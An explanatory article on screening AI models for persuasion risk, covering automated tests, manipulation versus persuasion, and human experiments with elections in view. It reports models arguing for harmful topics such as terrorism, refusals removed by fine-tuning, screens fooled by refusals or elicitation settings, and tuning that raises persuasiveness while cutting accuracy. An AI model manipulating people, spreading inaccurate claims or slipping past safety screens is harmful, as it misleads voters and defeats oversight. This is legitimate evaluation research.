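# Using low-cost persuasion tests to decide which AI models need election studies

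## How two-stage testing of AI persuasion works

Chatbots can write arguments that change what people believe, including some that bear on how people vote. American campaigns are already experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Companies, universities and public bodies therefore test the persuasiveness of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Studies that measure whether a model changes votes are too slow and expensive to run on every model. In two-stage testing, the evaluator runs a low-cost test, called the screen, on every model and a more expensive test, called the confirmatory study, only on the models that score high on the screen.

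Suppose a company is about to release a model called Heron. (Heron and its scores are invented.) The evaluator first has Heron hold 200 short conversations with a simulated listener, a second language model that plays a voter. Before each conversation, the evaluator randomly assigns Heron to argue for or against a policy. At the end, the listener must declare support or opposition, and the conversation counts as a success if that answer matches the side Heron argued. Heron succeeds in 124 conversations, a score of 62%. The evaluator had already set the threshold at 55%, and any model that scores at or above the threshold goes on to the confirmatory study, so Heron does too. If Heron had scored 50%, the evaluator would have passed it, which means only that nobody would have studied its persuasion further before release.

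*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on AI risks, describes a real test similar to this. One model tries to steer a simulated voter towards a randomly chosen position over several rounds. OpenAI's o4-mini always plays the voter, so the researchers can treat the voter's starting opinion as constant when they compare persuaders. They use the same measures to score the automated test and a version with human participants.

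In Heron's confirmatory study, the evaluator recruits 2,000 adults, asks each to rate their opinion of the policy from 0 to 100, and randomly assigns them to talk with Heron or to a control group that doesn't. Everyone then rates their opinion again. Suppose the Heron group moves an average of 7 points towards the side Heron argued, and the control group moves 2 points the same way. Heron's persuasive effect, the average change it causes compared with the control group, is then about 5 points, give or take sampling error. The evaluator had decided beforehand that an effect of 4 points or more matters. A high-effect model is one whose true effect on people is at least that large, and Heron appears to be one.

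Doctors screen patients on the same logic. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* explains that a medical screening test picks out people who should have further tests, but does not establish that they have a disease. In *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, Trevethan (2017) writes that such tests are attractive because they are cheaper, quicker and less invasive than a diagnosis, though they are well known to be imperfect. He also prefers the term "reference standard" to "gold standard" for the authoritative test, because that test can be wrong too. This caution applies even more to persuasion, because Heron moved opinions on a 100-point scale but nobody has yet shown that it changed a vote.

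### Four levels of measurement

Automated tests with no human participants cost the least. Language models generate the conversations and usually score them, so evaluators can run many conversations and repeat them for each new model. They can also test topics such as recruitment to terrorism, where experiments on people are often ethically infeasible, as Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's the Thought that Counts*. Automated tests with a simulated listener assume that a language model responds to argument roughly as a person would, an assumption Kowal and colleagues describe as widely disputed.

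Conversation experiments test a model's persuasion on human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the basic reason for their extra cost, which is that manipulation succeeds only when a person changes their mind, so a test without people cannot observe that success. In the study, participants rate a belief on a scale of 0 to 100, then either chat with the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of information cards. They then rate the belief again and are given two more tasks, one asking for a commitment in principle and the other for a commitment of money.

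The information cards that the control group reads favour one side of the question, as the model does, so the comparison measures how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The same model would probably show a larger effect against a control group that read nothing on the topic, so two persuasive effects are comparable only if the control groups did similar things.

Election studies recruit people who can vote in a particular election and measure whom they prefer, how firmly, and whether they intend to vote. Researchers have to reach these people at the right time, often more than once, which is a large part of why the studies cost so much. Because ballots are secret, researchers usually have to rely on participants' own reports of how they voted.

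The last thing to estimate is the effect on an actual election result. A voter study can show that a model persuades the people who talk to it, but its effect on the result also depends on how many voters talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) treats that exposure as a separate quantity with its own cost. Suppose a model changes the vote of 3 in every 100 people who discuss the election with it, and 2 in every 100 voters do so. It then changes 6 votes in every 10,000, which could decide a very close race but not most races. This figure leaves out the effect of any chatbot a rival campaign might use. Researchers also cannot rerun the election without the model, so a claim about its effect on the result rests on estimates and assumptions in a way that a randomised experiment does not.

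These levels fit within an older scheme. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety testing into three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and what happens to society. Automated tests belong to the capability layer, conversation experiments and voter studies to the human layer, and election results to the societal layer. Weidinger and colleagues consider capability tests an early indicator of harm, but insufficient on their own. They also say that the layers are not ranked by importance or ordered in time, and that evaluators can work on all three at once. The reason to start with the cheapest tests is therefore to save money, and an evaluator with a large enough budget could skip the screen.

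The same experiment can serve as a confirmatory study at one stage and a screen at the next. The conversation experiment was the confirmatory study for Heron's automated test. But an experiment with 2,000 participants is quicker and cheaper than a study that follows voters through a campaign, so an evaluator can also use its result as a second screen, with its own threshold, and run voter studies only on the models that score above it. A statement that "the screen predicts the confirmatory study" is therefore unclear unless it names the two tests.

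### Persuasion and manipulation

Heron's 5 points measure persuasion, meaning any communication that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. They do not show that Heron manipulated anyone. Many evaluators use the distinction from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which divides persuasion by method. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's ability to decide for themselves.

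A voter might ask a chatbot about two candidates for mayor. If the chatbot describes both candidates' housing records, gives the city's rent figures, and uses them to argue that one candidate's plan would produce more homes, that is rational persuasion, even if it wins the vote. But if the voter has mentioned being nervous about crime, the chatbot might present a single nearby burglary as the start of a crime wave that the other candidate would allow. El-Sayed and colleagues list this technique, treating an isolated incident as a trend to stir up fear, as a manipulative strategy.

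Manipulation need not involve a false statement. Deception, which means planting false beliefs, is only one kind of manipulation. Guilt and fear can override a person's judgement even when every sentence is true, as when a message uses a real burglary to frighten someone, so checking a message's facts does not test whether it is manipulative.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on exercise but also shames the client about their body. Political arguments often contain similar mixtures. Persuasion tests add a complication because they usually tell the model to argue for one side, and advocates leave things out. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features that can distort a person's choice, but debaters aren't normally expected to volunteer the other side's best evidence. Two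 reasonable people marking the same Heron transcript could disagree about where advocacy ends, so an evaluator who reports a manipulation rate has to publish the marking rules too.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that the method of influence does to a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. On their account, rational persuasion causes no process harm and manipulation always causes some, but either can lead to outcome harm. One of their political examples is a voting-advice chatbot that persuades a user to vote for a candidate who campaigned against one of the user's core values. The vote is the outcome harm, and if the chatbot persuaded the user by misdescribing the candidate, there is process harm as well.

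Either can also occur without the other. A voter who sees through the burglary story and votes as planned has been the target of an attempt to undermine their judgement, but suffers no bad outcome. A voter persuaded by accurate figures to support the housing plan may find a year later that it was a disaster for their street, for reasons nobody's figures included. This voter has suffered outcome harm even though the argument was legitimate.

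Before a model is released, an evaluator can look for process harm in transcripts, but outcome harm is harder to observe. Akbulut and colleagues require two conditions for outcome harm: the person's belief or behaviour changes, and the change goes against the person's own interest. Heron's 5-point effect meets at most the first condition, since some of the participants who changed their opinions may have ended up with ones that suit them better.

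### Propensity and persuasive effect

Propensity is how often a model attempts persuasion, or uses manipulative techniques, under given instructions. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the Akbulut study, King (2026) distinguishes efficacy, which is whether the AI changes minds, from propensity, which is how often it tries manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues use the frequency of manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm and the change in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because participants may have changed their minds in response to the honest parts of the conversation.

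The phrase "under given instructions" matters because a model has no single propensity to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues test their model under two sets of instructions. In the explicit condition, they give it a hidden goal and tell it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they give it the hidden goal without the techniques and tell it not to deceive. A count from the explicit condition gives some indication of what a malicious user could obtain, while a count from the other is closer to what the model does when manipulation is only one available way to reach its goal.

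Kowal and colleagues go further and leave success out of their measure. They count as a persuasion attempt any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. They argue that an attempt that fails on one listener may succeed on another, and that a model willing to argue for joining a terrorist group already has a gap in its safeguards. This is a good argument for measuring propensity, but propensity doesn't measure effect, since a model can attempt persuasion every time and be very bad at it.

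A screen can mistake a model's refusal to persuade for an inability to persuade. Suppose Heron had refused to discuss politics in half its conversations and the evaluator had scored each refusal as a failure to persuade. Its score would have dropped below the threshold, and the evaluator would have passed it without an election study. But a campaign that got around the refusals would have had a model as persuasive as before. Evaluators try to address this problem through elicitation, which uses prompting, tools and extra training to bring out what a model can do. With little elicitation, a low score may reflect refusals more than weak arguments.

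### Sensitivity and specificity

Heron's correct referral is little evidence of how well the screen works, because it is only one case. To judge the screen, an evaluator needs many models and must know, for each one, both the screen's decision and whether the model is actually high-effect. Suppose there are 50 models, also invented, and confirmatory studies of all of them find that 10 are high-effect.

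| | High-effect models | All other models |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to a confirmatory study | 8 (correct referrals) | 6 (unneeded studies) |
| Passed | 2 (misses) | 34 (correct passes) |

Sensitivity is the share of high-effect models that the screen refers, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of all other models that the screen passes, here 34 out of 40, or 85%. Each figure comes from a single column. Both depend on the screen's threshold and on how large an effect counts as high, because changing the threshold would move models between rows and changing the definition of a high effect would move them between columns.

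Of the 14 models the screen referred (top row), 8 were high-effect, so a referred model had a 57% chance of being high-effect. Trevethan warns against reading the 80% as this chance: a dog probably has four legs, but that doesn't mean an animal with four legs is probably a dog. The 57% would fall if high-effect models were rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

In ordinary use, the evaluator cannot fill in the bottom row of this table, because low-scoring models are not studied further. The evaluator learns how many of the 14 referred models have high effects, but not how many of the 36 passed models do. Sensitivity and specificity each require a count from that row. An evaluator who assumes there were no misses because none were observed will compute a sensitivity of 8 out of 8, or 100%, even though the screen missed two high-effect models. Statisticians call this error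 verification bias. The straightforward remedy is to run election studies on some of the low-scoring models, but this adds back some of the expense the screen was meant to avoid.

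## What automated persuasion tests measure

Heron's screen was one type of automated test. The main types are attempt tests, simulated-listener tests, technique counts and conversation games. They can give very different scores to the same model, or even to the same conversation.

Suppose the evaluator tells Heron to argue against a new tram line. The simulated listener plays a resident whose mother lives near a planned stop. Its support for the line starts at 6 on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Heron writes that a gang robbed a man at a tram stop in another city last month, that crime follows trams, and that if anything happens to the resident's mother, the resident will have to live with having supported the line. The listener replies that one robbery proves nothing about trams, and again rates its support at 6.

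### Attempt tests

An attempt test measures how likely a model is to try to persuade. Kowal and colleagues built one, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. It uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. Two categories are harmless facts and harmless opinions, such as the claim that cake is better than pie. The others are controversial social and political questions, conspiracy theories, arguments for undermining human control of AI, and "non-controversially harmful" topics, which include mass murder, torture and human trafficking.

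The model under test receives a statement and an instruction to persuade a user to believe it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, plays a sceptical user whose belief in the statement starts between 0 and 20 out of 100. They talk for three rounds. GPT-4o also judges the conversation, marking each of the tested model's messages as an attempt to persuade or no attempt, whether or not the user's belief changes. Another model identifies refusals. The score is the share of responses that are attempts. Heron's tram message is plainly an attempt, so it gets the highest possible mark.

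The judge gives only a yes or no because finer scales didn't work. When Kowal and colleagues told a persuader to argue at a given intensity out of 100 and asked the judge to estimate that intensity, the judge did little better than chance. Its yes-or-no verdicts were more reliable. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, excluding refusals because they were too easy to classify, and the judge agreed with their majority view 84% of the time. Agreement fell to 77% on the harmful topics, which is a weakness because the test matters most there.

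Kowal and colleagues say the test takes about 10 minutes to run on a model they reach through a company's servers. Three rounds on each of 600 topics require 1,800 calls each to the tested model, the listener, the judge and the refusal checker, or 7,200 calls in all. At an assumed price of one cent per call, the test costs $72 per model.

Every model that Kowal and colleagues tested in 2025 was willing to argue for the harmless facts and opinions. But GPT-4o attempted persuasion on only 59 of the 100 harmful topics and Claude 4 Opus on about 30, while OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused almost all. When the researchers rewrote the harmful topics as direct requests for help, GPT-4o refused all 100. GPT-4o's safeguards stopped it from helping a user commit a crime, but they often failed when it was told to persuade someone else to commit one.

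FAR.AI repeated the test on newer models a few months later. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the harmful topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted it on about 90% of them, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's own safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also found it more prone to manipulate than earlier models.

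The 90% came from Gemini 3 Pro's low reasoning setting, which has the model think less before answering. On the high setting the rate was about 25%. Cutting two sentences from the instructions, one describing the exercise as a research study and the other urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, gave a rate of 75%. An evaluator who screens with an attempt test therefore has to fix the settings in advance and publish them. With a threshold of 50%, for example, the evaluator would refer Gemini 3 Pro for an election study on the low setting but not on the high one.

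### Simulated-listener tests

A simulated-listener test measures how far a language model playing the listener shifts its stated opinion during a conversation. Heron's screen was a crude version that recorded only which side the listener ended on. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used a finer version with 475 cases from online debates and earlier persuasion research, each built around a claim. The listener rates its support for the claim from 1 to 7, hears from the persuader for one round or three, and rates it again. The score is the average change towards the persuader's side. The tram exchange scores zero on this measure because the listener started and finished at 6.

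Raw changes are hard to compare across listeners, since a listener who starts at 6 on a scale that ends at 7 can rise by only one point. Some tests correct for this. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published automated tests and ran them on the same fifteen models. One of the nine divides the listener's change by the largest change possible in that direction. A listener who moves from 2 to 4 on its five-point scale has moved two of three possible points and scores 0.67.

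These tests are also cheap. Cheng and You's three-round version uses one opening rating, three messages and three replies per case, or about 3,300 calls per model. At one cent per call, testing a model would cost about $33.

A weakness of automated persuasion tests is that the score can depend more on which model plays the listener than on which model plays the persuader. Cheng and You kept one persuader, DeepSeek-R1, and changed the listener. A single round moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points on average and Mistral-7B by 1.48. A far smaller persuader, Llama-3.2-3B, moved Mistral-7B by 1.21. Comparing that 1.21 with DeepSeek-R1's 0.23 would make the small model look five times as persuasive, although nearly all of the difference came from the listeners.

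Using one listener for every model removes this error, but the choice of listener can still change both the models' scores and their ranking. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares an ordinary language-model listener with one that tracks its beliefs in a network of probabilities. A naive persuader shifted the ordinary listener by +0.076 and the network-based listener by −0.069, and the ranking of leading models also depended on the listener. Dementaviciute and colleagues found a milder effect when they replaced their usual listener, GPT-4.1-mini, with a Claude model in two tests. The new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order.

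The 55% threshold that Heron's evaluator set therefore applies only to the listener it used at the time. When a company retires that listener, the evaluator will have to rerun earlier models against a new listener and set the threshold again.

Some automated tests have no listener. In one of the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, the model rewrites 230 texts to make them more persuasive, and a scorer trained on human judgements compares each rewrite with the original. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) classes ratings of message quality as proxy measures, which may suggest persuasiveness but don't prove that anyone's opinion changed.

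### Technique counts

A technique count measures how often a model uses particular methods of influence. The evaluator needs transcripts, which can come from any other test, and a list of techniques with definitions. A judge model reads each message and marks the techniques it finds. Akbulut and colleagues' frequency of manipulative cues is one such score.

Heron's tram message presents one robbery as a trend and uses guilt about the resident's mother, so a judge with both techniques on its list should mark two. The exchange scores high as an attempt, zero for its effect on the listener, and high for manipulative technique. If Heron had instead given accurate figures on the line's cost and expected passengers, and the listener's rating had dropped from 6 to 4, the attempt score would be the same, the listener score would be 2 points, and the technique count would be zero.

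Evaluators can turn the judge's marks into a score by reporting the share of messages that contain at least one technique or the average number of techniques per message. If one model uses five techniques in one message out of ten, and another uses one technique in each of five messages out of ten, both average 0.5 techniques per message, but their shares are 10% and 50%. Long messages also leave more room for techniques, so a wordy model may score higher for that reason alone.

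The count adds one judge call per message. If Heron wrote five messages in each of its 200 conversations, that would be 1,000 calls, or $10 at the same assumed price.

The list of techniques determines what the judge can find. Cheng and You had a language model classify the strategies in their persuaders' messages, using categories from research on human persuasion. The most common were evidence, credibility and impact. These labels describe a style of argument but give little indication of manipulation, because an appeal to credibility may cite a real expert or an invented one, and a judge that reads only the transcript often can't tell which.

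A test can also describe manipulative strategies to the model but score only how persuasive it is. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted one of the nine tests in their comparison from *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025). It offers the model fifteen manipulative strategies for winning over a reluctant listener but doesn't require it to use any. The judge then rates the attempt from 1 to 5 for effectiveness. A model that won the listener over honestly could get the same 5 as one that relied on guilt, so the score isn't a count of the manipulative techniques used.

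A count from one setting may not predict a model's behaviour in another. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zaman and colleagues, who ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings. The average correlation between rankings from different settings was only 0.055. Six models is a small sample, but the result suggests that Heron's behaviour in arguments about trams would be a poor guide to its behaviour when selling insurance.

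### Conversation games

A conversation game measures whether one model can get another to say or do a specific thing. In OpenAI's MakeMeSay, the persuader has to get an unsuspecting listener to say a codeword without saying it first. If the word is "harbour", the persuader might ask about holidays by the sea. The persuader wins if the listener says the word within 15 rounds and then can't identify it as the codeword. The score is the share of games the persuader wins.

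In MakeMePay, also from OpenAI, the persuader plays a con artist, and the listener has $100 that it can give away. The score is the average amount it gives. In both games, the outcome is an event in the transcript, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely on the listener's report of its own opinion. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran MakeMeSay with 50 codewords and MakeMePay 250 times per model. At one cent per message, these runs cost at most $15 and $50, respectively.

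Companies have used MakeMeSay results as evidence about manipulation risk. It is the only test in the harmful manipulation section of xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model. The opponent was Grok 3 Mini, an older and smaller xAI model, with reasoning turned off. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for the earlier Grok 4. xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 doesn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, because it did poorly even on what xAI considers a particularly simple test of manipulation.

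One win rate is weak evidence for that conclusion. The argument works only if a model must be good at the game to be good at changing people's minds, and there is little reason to think so. Steering a chat towards the word "harbour" while hiding the purpose requires misdirection, whereas arguing about a tram line requires knowing the subject and answering objections. A model could be bad at the first and good at the second. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' comparison, the MakeMeSay ranking had a correlation of 0.52 with the average ranking from the other tests, so the game is informative but can't replace them.

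The figures are also hard to interpret. xAI doesn't state how many games it ran. With 100 games per model, the standard error of the difference between 8% and 13% would be about 4 percentage points, so the apparent decline since Grok 4 could easily be chance. xAI reports no human baseline, so readers can't tell whether 8% would be a poor result for a person. It did test Grok 4.20 without its safeguards, which makes it less likely that the model lost by refusing to play.

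### What each type leaves out

A refusal can hide a model's ability to persuade. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' comparison, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero on MakeMeSay because it refused every game and the researchers counted each refusal as zero. The same model ranked first or second on four of the five tests of rational persuasion.

Some refusals are hard to spot. In another of the nine tests, the model is told to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false answer to a factual question, and the listener then answers the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the falsehood instead of supporting it. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that did support the falsehood, GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the listener 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the models. The 91% may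 overstate its persuasiveness, because the falsehoods it supported could be the easier ones to defend. Even so, its low overall score came largely from refusing to support falsehoods.

Researchers have no agreed rule for scoring refusals, and five of the seven academic studies behind the nine tests don't mention them. Counting refusals as zero measures how persuasive the model is as the public would meet it, while leaving them out measures how persuasive it is when it cooperates. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately from success. The score without refusals matters a great deal for a screen, because safeguards can be fragile. Kowal and colleagues gave GPT-4o a small amount of extra training to remove its refusals, and its refusal rates on the five kinds of harmful topic fell from between 9% and 39% to 2% or less.

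Attempt tests don't measure whether persuasion succeeds. APE also doesn't measure what a model does unprompted, because its instructions always tell the model to persuade. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that APE doesn't test for an AI that builds a user's trust over time in order to mislead them later.

A simulated-listener score doesn't measure how the listener was persuaded. The listener's move from 6 to 4 on the tram line would count as 2 points whether Heron's passenger figures were real or made up. Technique counts don't measure whether a technique worked, and they miss harm that doesn't look like a technique, such as a false cost estimate in a calm, well-organised paragraph. Conversation games don't measure opinions, because a listener can say "harbour" without changing its mind about anything.

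Because of these gaps, the choice of test strongly affects which models look dangerous. Seven different models came first across Dementaviciute and colleagues' nine tests. For the eight tests with stable scores, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.25, and excluding refusals raised it only to 0.34. The agreement came mostly from the small models, which most tests ranked near the bottom, and some of it reflected general ability more than persuasion. The ranking from the simulated-listener test that corrects for the starting opinion had a correlation of 0.90 with the models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and instruction-following, so an evaluator could have produced much the same ranking without a persuasion test.

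Among the five most capable models, the average correlation between tests was 0.00. Five models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and all nine tests were adapted from the originals. But safety rules mainly concern the most capable models, and an evaluator who picks a single automated test for them may be unknowingly deciding which ones get an election study.

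## What conversation experiments with people show

When automated tests disagree about which model is most persuasive, an evaluator can settle the question only by measuring how much each model persuades people. Conversation experiments do this, and nearly all of them use the same design.

### The standard design

Heron's confirmatory study and *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used the same design. Participants gave a first rating, were randomly assigned to the model or a control group, had a conversation, and gave a second rating. In the *Science* study, conversations with the models could run from 2 to 10 turns and averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers calculated the persuasive effect as the model group's average final rating minus the control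 group's.

Random assignment makes this subtraction fair because the two groups differ at the start only by chance. If people chose their own group, those who chose to discuss politics with a chatbot might be easier to persuade than those who didn't. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as second thoughts on seeing the same question twice, cancels out.

The first rating makes the estimate more precise. People's opinions differ from one another far more than a short conversation changes them, and this variation makes the effect harder to detect. Suppose final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 1,000 people. The standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/1000), or about 1.1 points. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating cuts the unexplained standard deviation to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points, and the standard error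 drops to about 0.7. Without the first rating, the evaluator would need nearly three times as many people for the same precision.

On these assumptions, Heron's effect of 5 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7 to 6.3 points. The evaluator's cut-off of 4 points lies inside that interval, so even with 2,000 participants there is some doubt about whether Heron is a high-effect model.

People who drop out can bias the comparison. If those who find the chatbot annoying quit, the people left in the model group will look more persuaded than the full group was. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues lost between 2% and 4% of participants after assignment, with some evidence that losses differed between groups. Their main results held when they reran the analysis with each missing final rating set equal to that person's first rating, which assumes no persuasion.

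### How the control group changes the estimate

Some participants in the same experiments read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o instead of talking with it. The message moved them 6.1 points more than the control group, which saw no persuasion. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than the message, or about 9 points more than the control group. With a cut-off of 4 points, GPT-4o is therefore a high-effect model when its conversations are compared with no persuasion, but not when they are compared with its written message. Google DeepMind's manipulation study made the stricter comparison, against a control group that read one-sided information cards.

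Control groups that receive no persuasion also differ in what they do instead. If the control group does nothing between the two ratings, the estimate includes any effect of just spending ten minutes with a chatbot. Other researchers give the control group an unrelated video or a chat about a neutral topic. The neutral chat best isolates the effect of persuasion, because the two groups then differ only in whether the model tries to persuade.

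### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. The average effect was 9.4 points. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

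The researchers randomly varied the model's size, instructions and training, and the information it was given about the participant, which let them estimate the effect of each.

| Change | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
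| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |

The gain from size is clearest among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, which companies train further using undisclosed methods, size didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, although both are thought to be much larger. The effect of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 8.6 points. The two GPT-4o versions differed this much despite sharing a name and, as far as outsiders can tell, a size, so passing the August version would not have justified passing the March one.

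Personalisation had little effect. The researchers gave models each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some conditions also details such as age, gender and party. No method of using this information added more than 1 point.

The instructions given to the model mattered more. Each model received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others described strategies such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. The information prompt, an instruction to present a lot of facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing (drawing out the other person's views before arguing) have a good record among human campaigners, but both were less persuasive than the basic prompt.

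The researchers also tried two kinds of extra training, and report that post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect. They got better results with a reward model, a second model they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the persuader drafts at least 12 replies, and the reward model picks the one it predicts will be most persuasive. Commercial models gained less from this, possibly because their drafts are too similar for the choice to matter much.

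### The loss of accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted claims above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 GPT-4o, only 62% were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the others. That version of GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor.

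The number of claims a model made predicted its persuasiveness much better than their inaccuracy did, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points of extra effect. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehood doesn't seem to be what persuaded people. Accuracy apparently falls when a model is pushed to produce more facts.

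This makes persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation. When more than a third of the claims in an information-heavy conversation are inaccurate, the listener is weighing false evidence, even though the conversation looks like rational persuasion.

### Why a score needs its elicitation stated

Llama-3.1-8B is a small model that anyone can download. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, its effect rose from about 6 points to 9 when the reward model chose its replies, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. If an evaluator had set a threshold of 8 points, the released model would have fallen below it, but adding the reward model would have raised it above. Llama itself hadn't changed, so no test of the released version alone could have measured the difference.

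The information prompt costs nothing, while building a reward model requires collecting tens of thousands of conversations with human participants. That is a real barrier for a lone troublemaker, but much less of one for a government or a large campaign, and a finished reward model can be copied.

A persuasion score is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with the prompt, any extra training, and the number of drafts the system chose from. A score of 6 points with a basic prompt and no extra training is useful to someone worried about ordinary users, but someone worried about a well-funded campaign needs the 9-point score.

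Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining the best model, prompt, personalisation and training. Picking the highest of many results exaggerates the effect, because some results are high by luck, so they used one part of the data to predict which conditions would be most persuasive and another part to measure the effect. The estimated effect was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed with the position. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

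### Seven frontier models compared

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models on 19,145 Americans and compared them with real campaign ads. The first experiment, in August 2025, covered Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The second, that November, covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again. The models argued about two policies, a $15 federal minimum wage and lower in-state college fees for illegal immigrants. Across both experiments, only one conversation ended with a model declining to persuade.

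Their main results can't be compared with the 0-to-100 figures above, because participants answered on a five-point scale and the researchers then counted each person as either on the model's side or not. An effect of 20 percentage points means that 20 more people in every 100 were on the model's side. A move from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement therefore counts in full, but a move from strong to mild disagreement doesn't count.

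On immigration, the chatbots had an average effect of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Their lead on the minimum wage is less certain because a fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used an estimate from their own earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjustment cut the video's effect from 9.7 to 5.9, against 13.6 for the chatbots, so about half of the chatbots' lead depends on it. On both issues, conversations persuaded people more than advertisements did, but some of the advantage may come from the extra time and attention, since the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds and a typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

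Differences between the models were smaller. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 had an effect of 22.4 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash 20.9, GPT-4.1 19.0 and Grok 4 18.8, each with a standard error of about 1.3. On the minimum wage, Claude again had the largest effect, at 15.9. Grok had the smallest effect on the full five-point scale, but a larger one than GPT-4.1 when the researchers counted only which side people were on. Effects varied more in the second experiment, from 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 11.8 for Grok 4.

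The direction of the argument mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 26.2 percentage points when it argued for a policy and 11.8 when it argued against one, and every other model showed the same pattern. The researchers always assigned the model to argue against the participant's existing view, so the two figures come from different groups of people. Opponents of these policies may have been easier to persuade than supporters.

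Chen and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the models is stable, with Claude first and Grok last. That is true of averages over the two prompts they used, a plain one and the information prompt from the *Science* paper. For each prompt separately, the second experiment gives these effects in percentage points:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
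| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

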